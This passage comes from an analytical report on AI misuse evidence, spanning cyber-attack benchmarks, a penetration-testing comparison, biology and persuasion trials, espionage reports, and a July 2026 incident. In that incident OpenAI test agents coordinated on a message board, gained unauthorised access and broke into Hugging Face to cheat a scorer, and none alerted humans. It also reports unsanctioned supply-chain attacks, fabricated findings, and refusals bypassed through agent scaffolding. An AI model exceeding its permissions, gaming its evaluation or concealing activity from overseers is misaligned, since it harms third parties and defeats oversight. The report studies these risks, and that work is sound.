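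The 19 models succeeded on between 10.7% and 69.3% of the 300 servers. The top rate is about four times Mythos Preview's in ExploitGym, but that doesn't make it more impressive. Exploits for known flaws are often public, and an agent that recognises the flaw may be able to reuse a published exploit, whereas ExploitGym's judges reject such copies.

The 300 servers also contain only 30 different flaws, so a model that scored 70% might always exploit 21 of them and never the other nine. In that case, trying again wouldn't help.

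Luo and colleagues found that the strongest models failed mostly because they had inadequate tools or used their tools badly, and less because of poor reasoning. If so, better tools could raise the success rate without improving the model. Luo and colleagues also stress that controlling one server is only the start of a serious attack. A real attacker would usually have to move on to other computers, past decoys and active defences.

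Weaker models often complete some steps of an attack but not all of them. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested four open models on ten practice machines from Hack the Box, a training platform for security enthusiasts. The testers told each agent what kinds of flaws were present and which intermediate steps to complete. The models completed 41% to 54% of the steps on average, but none of them fully took over any machine. The execution form predicts this result, because completing half the steps is of little use when an attack requires all of them.

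### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

AISI built a much longer test, a cyber range called The Last Ones. The agent starts outside a simulated company network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the final goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap in AISI's tests of narrow cyber tasks.

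The Decoder reported that in AISI's first published comparison with Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version finished 6 of 10 attempts and also cleared AISI's other range. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's initial evaluation, and AISI's May update put the figure at 3 of 10.

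These results are impressive for such a long plan. If an agent is equally likely to succeed at each step and any mistake ends the attack, it needs a 96.3% chance of success per step to finish a 32-step attack 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time.

However, Mythos Preview's failures don't fit that model very well. An agent that was 96.3% reliable at every step would average about 18 steps per attempt, but AISI observed an average of 22. Since the three successful attempts account for 96 steps, the seven failures must have averaged almost 18 each, whereas the model predicts about 12. Ten attempts are too few to settle the question, but the results are consistent with an agent that got through the early steps fairly easily and had trouble with a few later ones. If so, a person who could do those few steps might raise the agent's completion rate a lot.

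### What a 30% completion rate means

Three successes in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60%. The improvement from 3 to 6 could also be luck, since two agents that each finish 45% of their attempts would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts each about 26% of the time. The exact percentage is less informative than the fact that several runs finished, since earlier models never did.

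All ten of AISI's attempts were on the same network, so they provide evidence about retries. An agent that fails The Last Ones may well succeed if someone runs it again. If attempts are independent, three of them give a 66% chance of at least one success. But AISI's result doesn't show how many other networks the agent could break into. ExploitGym covers hundreds of targets, but its single attempts don't show how much retries would help.

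Some further evidence suggests that an agent can fail against a fixed target by chance. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran each of four older models 100 times against one target with three vulnerable services. A Claude model exploited all three services in 61 runs and none in 31. A Gemini model exploited all three in 85 runs and none in 8. Someone who had seen only one of the failed runs could have wrongly concluded that the model was harmless.

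The 30% doesn't estimate how often a real attack would succeed, mainly because The Last Ones has no active defenders. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* cautions that the test environment limits what can be concluded from the three successes. Defenders could stop some of the attempts that succeeded on the range and lock attackers out after failed ones.

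To judge its risk, a hospital would need to know how closely its network resembles the test range, how many times an attacker would try, and whether its staff would notice. It can't learn any of these things from the agent's success rate at other work.

### Professionals and agents on a live network

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the flaws. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared ten of these professionals with AI agents on a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 computers and other devices. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model sends other models to investigate different targets at the same time and another component checks what they find.

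Participants earned points for the severity of the flaws they found and for technical difficulty. The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second, with 95.2 points to the winning professional's 111.4. It used several models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for most of the work. The other version used GPT-5 throughout and came seventh out of the 15 people and agents that reported anything.

The choice of agent software made a large difference on the live network. GPT-5 beat half the professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS but came last when it ran in CyAgent, a simpler system. On the Cybench puzzles, it scored 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. The puzzle scores therefore barely predicted the difference on the live network. Lin and colleagues think ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep track of a complicated search but doesn't add security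 knowledge.

Dhakal (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, recommends that evaluators test a plain agent with the same model before crediting an agent's design for its results. Newer models substantially improve results even when the surrounding software stays the same. The GPT-5 comparison holds the model constant but includes only one run per system. ARTEMIS used models from 2025, so its placing probably understates what the same software could do with newer models.

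ARTEMIS made mistakes that professionals rarely made. Two of the better version's 11 findings were invalid, as were five of the other version's 11. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at the screen would have seen.

False reports are a bigger problem for a company than for a criminal. The company has to pay someone to investigate each one, while a criminal can try a reported password and quickly find out that it doesn't work. But the criminal's failed attempts can attract attention, so false reports can still protect a monitored network.

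ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces because it relies on text commands. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that let them control a Windows machine through a web page. ARTEMIS couldn't work the page properly, reported some minor problems with it and moved on. On another server, relying on text commands was an advantage. The professionals gave up because their browsers wouldn't open the server's outdated web page, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in. This failure and this success would cancel out in an average across targets.

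Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each one with at least one level of hint, although more help didn't always lead to success. They conclude that it had more trouble noticing a promising flaw than exploiting one. A person who gave ARTEMIS useful hints could therefore get better results from it than it achieved alone.

Two of the other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused to take part. ARTEMIS did not refuse, although it used models from the same families. Lin and colleagues attribute this to ARTEMIS's software and instructions. So a model's refusal in one setup is weak evidence that nobody can use it for attacks.

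The cheaper ARTEMIS version cost about $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional, and could investigate up to eight targets at once. A fairly unreliable agent may therefore find more flaws per dollar than an expert.

The professionals and agents faced easier conditions than a real intruder would, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have stopped. But participants had only ten hours of active work, while most penetration tests last one to two weeks. Lin and colleagues say their samples were too small for strong statistical conclusions, and ARTEMIS's second place depends on a single run. Still, the experiment shows that an agent with obvious weaknesses could find serious flaws in a large, working network.

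### Attacks that nobody requested

In ExploitGym and The Last Ones, researchers tell the agent to attack, so its score mostly reflects skill. Researchers have to test separately whether the agent would attack someone without being told to.

On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous activity, were off.

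These rates don't mean that Astra was 4.6 times as inclined to attack. To complete an attack, an agent has to try it and also be good enough to finish:

chance of a completed attack = chance of trying × chance of finishing if it tries.

Suppose, for illustration, that both models attempted attacks in 40% of runs. Astra would complete attacks in 29.2% of runs if 73% of its attempts succeeded, and Sol would complete them in 6.3% of runs if about 16% of its attempts succeeded. The difference would then come entirely from skill. Comparing the models' inclination to attack would require knowing how often each one started an attack, including attempts that failed.

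Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket. Astra's system card, the document in which OpenAI reports the model's test results, describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra was much less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in browsing and workplace tests.

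Socket objects that the launch announcement left out less favourable results from outside testers. The system card included some of them, such as simulated supply-chain attacks on open-source maintainers in which Astra created fake identities. OpenAI's results and the outside testers' results could both be accurate, because a model that respects limits in one situation may ignore them in another. Astra could therefore behave as AISI saw despite scoring 0% in OpenAI's test, and AISI's 29.2% isn't an estimate of how often it would attack during ordinary office work.

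An agent's skill matters most when a criminal has got around its safeguards, because the criminal supplies the intention to attack. When an honest company gives an agent wide permissions, nobody wants an attack, so the agent's own inclination matters more. A test of skill can also expose inclination by accident. AISI has disclosed that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation of 122 runs.

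### Which limits still hold

In late 2025, Irregular asked why models that could solve expert puzzles hadn't led to a wave of fully automated break-ins. It concluded that models were good at tactics but bad at strategy. They usually wrote correct commands and suggested sensible next steps, but they lost track of the network and failed to work out what to try when a route was blocked. In large or noisy environments, they depended on people to set goals and correct errors. Irregular considered long attack chains an effective barrier but was cautious about relying on models' limitations for lasting protection.

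Later results have considerably weakened that barrier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 can sometimes complete a 32-step chain without help. The Last Ones is still an artificial network whose designers made sure that a route existed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, removes that advantage by testing the agent on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaw and no prepared route. Astra did much better than the comparison model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

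Large computing budgets are a weaker reason to discount these results than they used to be. Few ordinary users would put 100 million tokens into one attempt at a network, so AISI's results overstate what a casual attacker could do. But GPT-5.5's exploits cost about $260 each and the cheaper ARTEMIS run cost $291 for 16 hours, which many criminals could afford. The Decoder noted that models on The Last Ones were still improving when they reached the token limit, so the published completion rates may understate what a well-funded group could achieve.

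Some sceptics think the companies exaggerate their models' cyber capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), they argue that GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Results from ExploitGym and The Last Ones broadly support this comparison, which is a good reason not to treat Mythos Preview as unique. But the comparison doesn't show that the skill is harmless, because a second company having such a model hardly reduces the danger.

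The scores may also mislead. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators have to check how an agent reached its goal before they count a success. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that evaluators are testing only "the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities". With extra training and human expertise, his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater sells automated security testing, but his point is fair, because a perfect score on an easy test doesn't show how an agent would do against a defended company.

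The lack of active defenders is the limitation that later results have done least to address. ExploitGym's protections are fixed features of the software and can't react to an attack. Luo and colleagues had no one watching their servers, and the university's staff let ARTEMIS continue when they would normally have stopped it. These tests estimate how often agents succeed, but not how often a failed attempt would get an attacker caught or locked out.

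## Trials and field reports: people working with uneven AI

The security tests mostly measured what agents can do alone, but a criminal or spy can take over the steps where an agent fails. The attempt still fails if the person and the agent are both bad at the same step.

### A biology trial with 153 beginners

The best controlled evidence on this comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which tested in a laboratory whether AI models help beginners with the kind of work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

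Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers set goals for five tasks but gave no instructions for reaching them. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

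Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might cut the chance of success by about a quarter, or it might more than double it. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

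Small gains at each step could in theory compound into a large one. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely on each of three independent tasks, success on all three would be 2.9 times as likely. But the same model's estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so there is little sign of compounding.

The main result is also less reassuring than it looks, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%). The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what beginners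 could do, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Why knowledge did not become laboratory success

Leading models had already beaten experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But experts write the questions for many of those tests, using technical terms a beginner may not know. In the laboratory, a beginner has to work out what to ask and judge whether the answer is right. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is why AI seems to help trained researchers more.

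The participants' chat logs fit this explanation. In the DNA assembly task, models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AISI had seen similar mistakes when models tried to design plasmids. An experienced biologist might have caught such mistakes, but most of these participants could not. The AI group requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

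Physical skill was another part of the problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photo for a model to analyse, and people who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

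These results support the execution form of the claim for beginners, who had the same gaps as the models. They are much weaker evidence about skilled people, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose a task has a planning stage and a hands-on stage, and AI helps only with planning.

| Person | Planning alone | Planning with AI | Hands-on stage | Whole task alone | Whole task with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
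| Beginner | 10% | 90% | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Technician who plans badly | 10% | 90% | 80% | 8% | 72% |
| Expert at both | 90% | 90% | 80% | 72% | 72% |

AI makes the beginner and the technician nine times as likely to succeed, but it doesn't help the expert. The beginner still almost always fails. The most worrying person in this example is the technician, who already has the skill the AI lacks and can use the AI for the other one.

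The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. On the other hand, the models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier AI could do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says tests clearly showed that the company's 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biology. It contrasts them with the company's current models, which have stricter safeguards.

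### Persuasion needs no laboratory

Persuading people by text involves no physical step, so AI can do most of the work itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The experiments used several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

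In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with a persuader, without being told whether it was a human or an AI, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows each human group's effect on agreement relative to the control group, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

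| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. Hackenburg and colleagues later let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's.

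The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. Its average message was 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their minds. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. A model that invents facts would be an unreliable research assistant, but it might be almost as persuasive as an accurate model, so an accuracy score would underestimate the danger if someone used it to mislead people.

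In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Fading matters a lot to a political campaign that needs votes next year, but it may matter less to a fraudster who gets the money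 during the conversation, although the experiments did not test fraud.

The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to chat, whereas a real campaign would have to create accounts, reach people and hold their attention. Persuasive skill is therefore only part of what it takes to cause harm, but people who already run scams or political campaigns know how to do much of the rest.

### An espionage campaign in which AI did most of the work

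Hacking is digital work too, but a failed attempt can alert the victim. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. The company calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

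Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most consequential steps, such as moving from scouting to attack, using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and deciding what data to take. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

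As in Kremer's staged production, people did the steps where mistakes would do the most damage. They therefore mattered more than their 10% to 20% share of the work suggests. Without them, the campaign might have failed if the AI could not have chosen a useful target or recognised a false lead.

Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. For this group, they were more of an inconvenience than a barrier, because people were there to check the results.

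The group got into few of its targets, about one in six if "a handful" means five, but its successes included large technology companies and government agencies.

The campaign gives only mixed support to the version of the claim about detection. Anthropic noticed and stopped it, but says that the attack's sustained activity, rather than clumsy mistakes, triggered detection. The discovery also depended on the attackers using a model that Anthropic runs. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have been watching.

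### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security experts were sceptical. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some called the account "made up" and others thought Anthropic had overstated the incident. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports particular criticism of the claim that the attack was nearly autonomous. Experts cited in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought that the company had probably played down the human role, and that its report showed only that AI speeds up attacks, which professionals already knew.

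Another complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic could check the story. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that the paper contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses or file signatures that other organisations can look for in their own systems. A column in SC Media pointed out that major disclosures of state espionage usually come with government coordination, statements from victims and independent analysis.

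The 80% to 90% figure is also uncertain because Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. If the operators spent days testing stolen passwords or planning with other tools, that work would not appear in Anthropic's logs, and the human share would look too small. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and useful for defence, though it did admit that Claude invented findings.

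Exactly how the work was split matters less for whether people can fill an agent's gaps. Even if the operators did half of it, people and an unreliable agent would still have broken into real organisations together. But this assumes the intrusions happened as Anthropic describes.

Anthropic's later disclosures are somewhat easier to check. Its September 2026 report gives indicators of compromise for several cases. It also describes a Russian espionage group that used hotel Wi-Fi systems to deliver malware, a method Microsoft had reported that July. Anthropic says GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals.

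### How much the operator's skill matters

If people fill an agent's gaps, more skilled people should usually achieve more with it. Cisco's security research group, Talos, studied records of hackers' conversations with AI models and concluded in *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) that an attacker's existing skill largely determines how effectively they can use AI. Beginners could make malicious programs that technically worked, but the programs did little and the beginners struggled to improve them. Advanced users built effective hacking platforms or collected previously unknown software flaws to disclose or sell.

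One of the beginners had little understanding of programming but got an AI to write software for flooding websites with traffic. This person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs that could generate the traffic. So even someone with little technical skill may have something an AI lacks, in this case a supply of other people's devices.

Another person knew a lot about sending bulk email but was a much weaker programmer. The AI built and ran a system for testing tens of millions of addresses, and it spent much of its time fixing problems it had caused. The operator's knowledge of email filled some of the AI's gaps. The operator repeatedly noticed that the system's delivery figures made no sense and told the AI to find out why. But neither of them fixed the digital signatures that help email providers verify a sender, and Gmail eventually restricted the messages.

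Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) notes that the hackers exposed these records by accident. The sample therefore leaves out hackers careful enough to hide their records. If those hackers are also more skilled, Talos may have missed the most effective uses of AI. Talos also judged some hackers' skill from the same records that showed their results, so a hacker whose project went badly might look less skilled for that reason alone.

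Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, found a much weaker connection with skill. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account got a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the attacker's profile, the AI's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation.

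Both findings can be true because they are about different things. Guru and colleagues say that their score shows how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed, while Talos looked at how well people's projects worked. In the illustrative table above, AI makes the beginner and the technician each nine times as likely to succeed, so a measure of AI's contribution would be the same for both, even though the technician succeeds 16 times as often as the beginner.

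Guru and colleagues also found that most attackers used AI to prepare. For example, 69% used it to develop tools such as malware. Only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, which fits the view that agents are less useful in the later stages of an attack, where mistakes have worse consequences. However, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but Guru and colleagues also saw more low- and mid-skill attackers using AI in live operations.

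Anthropic went further in September 2026, claiming that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. In one case, criminals stole login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic says that such operators often don't understand the systems they've broken into and leave the details to the AI. If so, the agents are making up for the operators' weaknesses more than the operators are making up for theirs.

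But Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable rather than typical. Some of the attackers were also far from beginners. Two members of a Chinese espionage group were studying computing at university, and one had interned at a security company.

Existing expertise seems to matter more when the work is physical. The people who used Claude to write weapons software already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. Even so, a rocket test by a group in Yemen appears to have failed. Within hours, the group asked Claude to help find out why, so the failed test gave it information for the next attempt. Anthropic found no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

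### What each kind of evidence leaves out

Trials and field reports have almost opposite weaknesses.

| Evidence | Who used or faced the AI | Comparison | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology trial | Beginners using mid-2025 models | Beginners with only the internet | Experts and newer models |
| Persuasion experiments | Paid volunteers facing AI persuaders | Human persuaders and a control group | People who don't want to talk |
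| Anthropic's reports | Real attackers using Claude | None | Other companies' models and undetected misuse |
| Talos's records | Real attackers using several models | None | Attackers who kept their records hidden |

Without a comparison group, field reports can't show how much of the harm AI caused. The group behind GTG-1002 was well funded and professional, and might have broken into some of the same organisations without Claude. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but it can't rerun the operation without AI.

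Field reports also rarely show how many people tried and failed. Suppose one group succeeded at a campaign like GTG-1002's. A company that published only successes would publish the same report whether 20 groups had tried or 2,000, although the success rates would differ by a factor of 100. Even the 832 accounts don't solve this problem, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse.

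Researchers running a trial know exactly how many people tried a task, but they can miss rare successes. Suppose AI allowed one beginner in 100 to do something that no beginner could do without it. There would be a 46% chance that a group of 77 beginners included no one who could succeed with AI. The average effect on beginners would be tiny, but if thousands of people tried, dozens might succeed.

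At least for hacking, a practical experiment could solve some of these problems. Researchers could give current agents to a randomly chosen half of a group of professional penetration testers and have everyone attack the same network, with permission, while its usual defenders respond. They could then measure how much the agents help skilled people and how often failed attempts get the testers caught.

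## Incident reports: agents that reached systems without permission

In the security tests, either the network was artificial or its staff had agreed to let the attack continue. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had not agreed to this, and nobody had told the agents to attack the company.

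### From an exploit test to a real break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI was using it to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each assigned one flaw to exploit. It switched off its cyber classifiers because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

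Most of what outsiders know about the attack comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote the other after six days at OpenAI's offices. (One of them, Ajeya Cotra, debated Narayanan in 2025.) Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and Sol for the rest.

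The agents ended up with far more access than OpenAI had meant to give them.

| System | Access OpenAI intended | Access the agents obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents | None | A message board that about 1,200 agents used |
| The internet | None | Access through OpenAI's package store and a hacked cloud sandbox |
| OpenAI's package store | Installing software | Administrator control |
| Hugging Face | None | Code running on 41 data-processing workers, plus administrator-level access to a group of connected machines |

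The main message board began on 8 July, when an agent decided its task was impossible and left a request for help in the package store. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials left in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The next afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says the agents went from that foothold to high-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

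About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% joined in.

The agents took production passwords, some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the models and datasets it offers the public. The company had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the stolen credentials. The theft was serious, but the agents' aims limited the harm more than their abilities did, and someone who wanted to do damage could have done much more with the same access. One agent noticed that it held a key that could delete Hugging Face's running machines, but decided not to use it for that because of the "huge ethical risks" (the investigators' paraphrase).

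The agents completed the whole sequence against a real company, contrary to what the execution form of the claim predicts. Unlike GTG-1002, they had no human operators to choose targets or check results.

### Thousands of failures and one break-in

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes a timeline that Hugging Face reconstructed from about 17,600 of the attacking agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face says that most of the actions failed but that together they opened a way in (Fortune, 2026).

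If most of 17,600 actions failed, there were at least 8,801 failures. The agents would have survived all of them in only about one in 6,700 campaigns if each failure had a one-in-1,000 chance of ending the campaign. So d, the chance that a failure ends the attack, was probably much lower than one in 1,000 for most of those five days. Many failures were presumably commands that didn't work and that no defender would have noticed. The calculation also treats failures as independent, which they were not. But an action success rate below 50% gave Hugging Face very little protection.

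The agents' other projects went worse. They tried to trick ExploitGym's automatic scorer into passing them, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, they had found no general way to do this by 13 July. They built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack but never managed to swap them in. The patterns they announced in the timing of system resets turned out to be wrong. Several agents seem to have crashed their own runs in experiments. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, heard nothing and went ahead.

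Such agents could still succeed because they shared what they found. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of managing any given step. If the agents work alone, each has a one-in-a-million chance of completing all three steps, and the chance that at least one of the 700 does so is about 0.07%. If they share every success, only one agent needs to manage each step. The chance that at least one agent manages a given step is 1 − 0.99^700, or about 99.9%, so the chance that the group completes all three is about 99.7%.

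This assumes the agents succeed or fail independently, which copies of one model don't, so the real benefit of sharing is smaller. Still, this resembles what happened. One agent found the credentials and then a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private information. A second reproduced the method and posted it for everyone, and a third got its own commands to run. A typical agent's chance of breaking in alone would have been a poor guide to what the group could do.

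The board also let plans outlast the agents that made them. The agent that started the plan was running low on its computing budget when another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, so the first agent handed over its notes. The second agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become more random over long runs, but this is less reassuring if agents can store a plan where the next agent will find it.

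### How failure at the task led to the attack

In this incident, the agents went looking for other systems to break into in large part because they couldn't do the task. People who think that unreliability limits harm usually imagine that an agent will stop when it fails.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model tested by OpenAI has solved. Some of these probably involve flaws that can't be exploited. The 198 tasks are 22% of the test, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they were allowed to reason for longer. It had trained the research model not to give up, and during training it had sometimes rewarded models that got around an obstacle by breaking into something. On an impossible task, an agent that quit after ten minutes would have scored no worse than one that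 kept trying, and it would have been much safer.

The agents also misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that ExploitGym accepts as proof of success. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the code, so submitting one would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, in which AI judges check whether the exploit used the right flaw, and they expected such a judge to read their records and disqualify them. They did much of what followed, including attacking Hugging Face, to fool this nonexistent judge.

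The reports differ somewhat on what the agents hoped to find. Hugging Face believes they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI describes their aim similarly. Wijk and colleagues think most of them mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model judged that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, but the investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. On either account, the agents targeted Hugging Face as a way to cheat on a test.

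The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that OpenAI had not authorised them to attack Hugging Face. One noted this and concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed more restraint. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from a hacked account because it considered that social engineering (tricking a person into giving access).

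No agent in the roughly 1,300 transcripts tried to alert a human. A search found only three to six that considered it.

### What people noticed, and when

This incident is the best available test of the detection form of the claim, because the agents revealed their activity several times before they reached Hugging Face.

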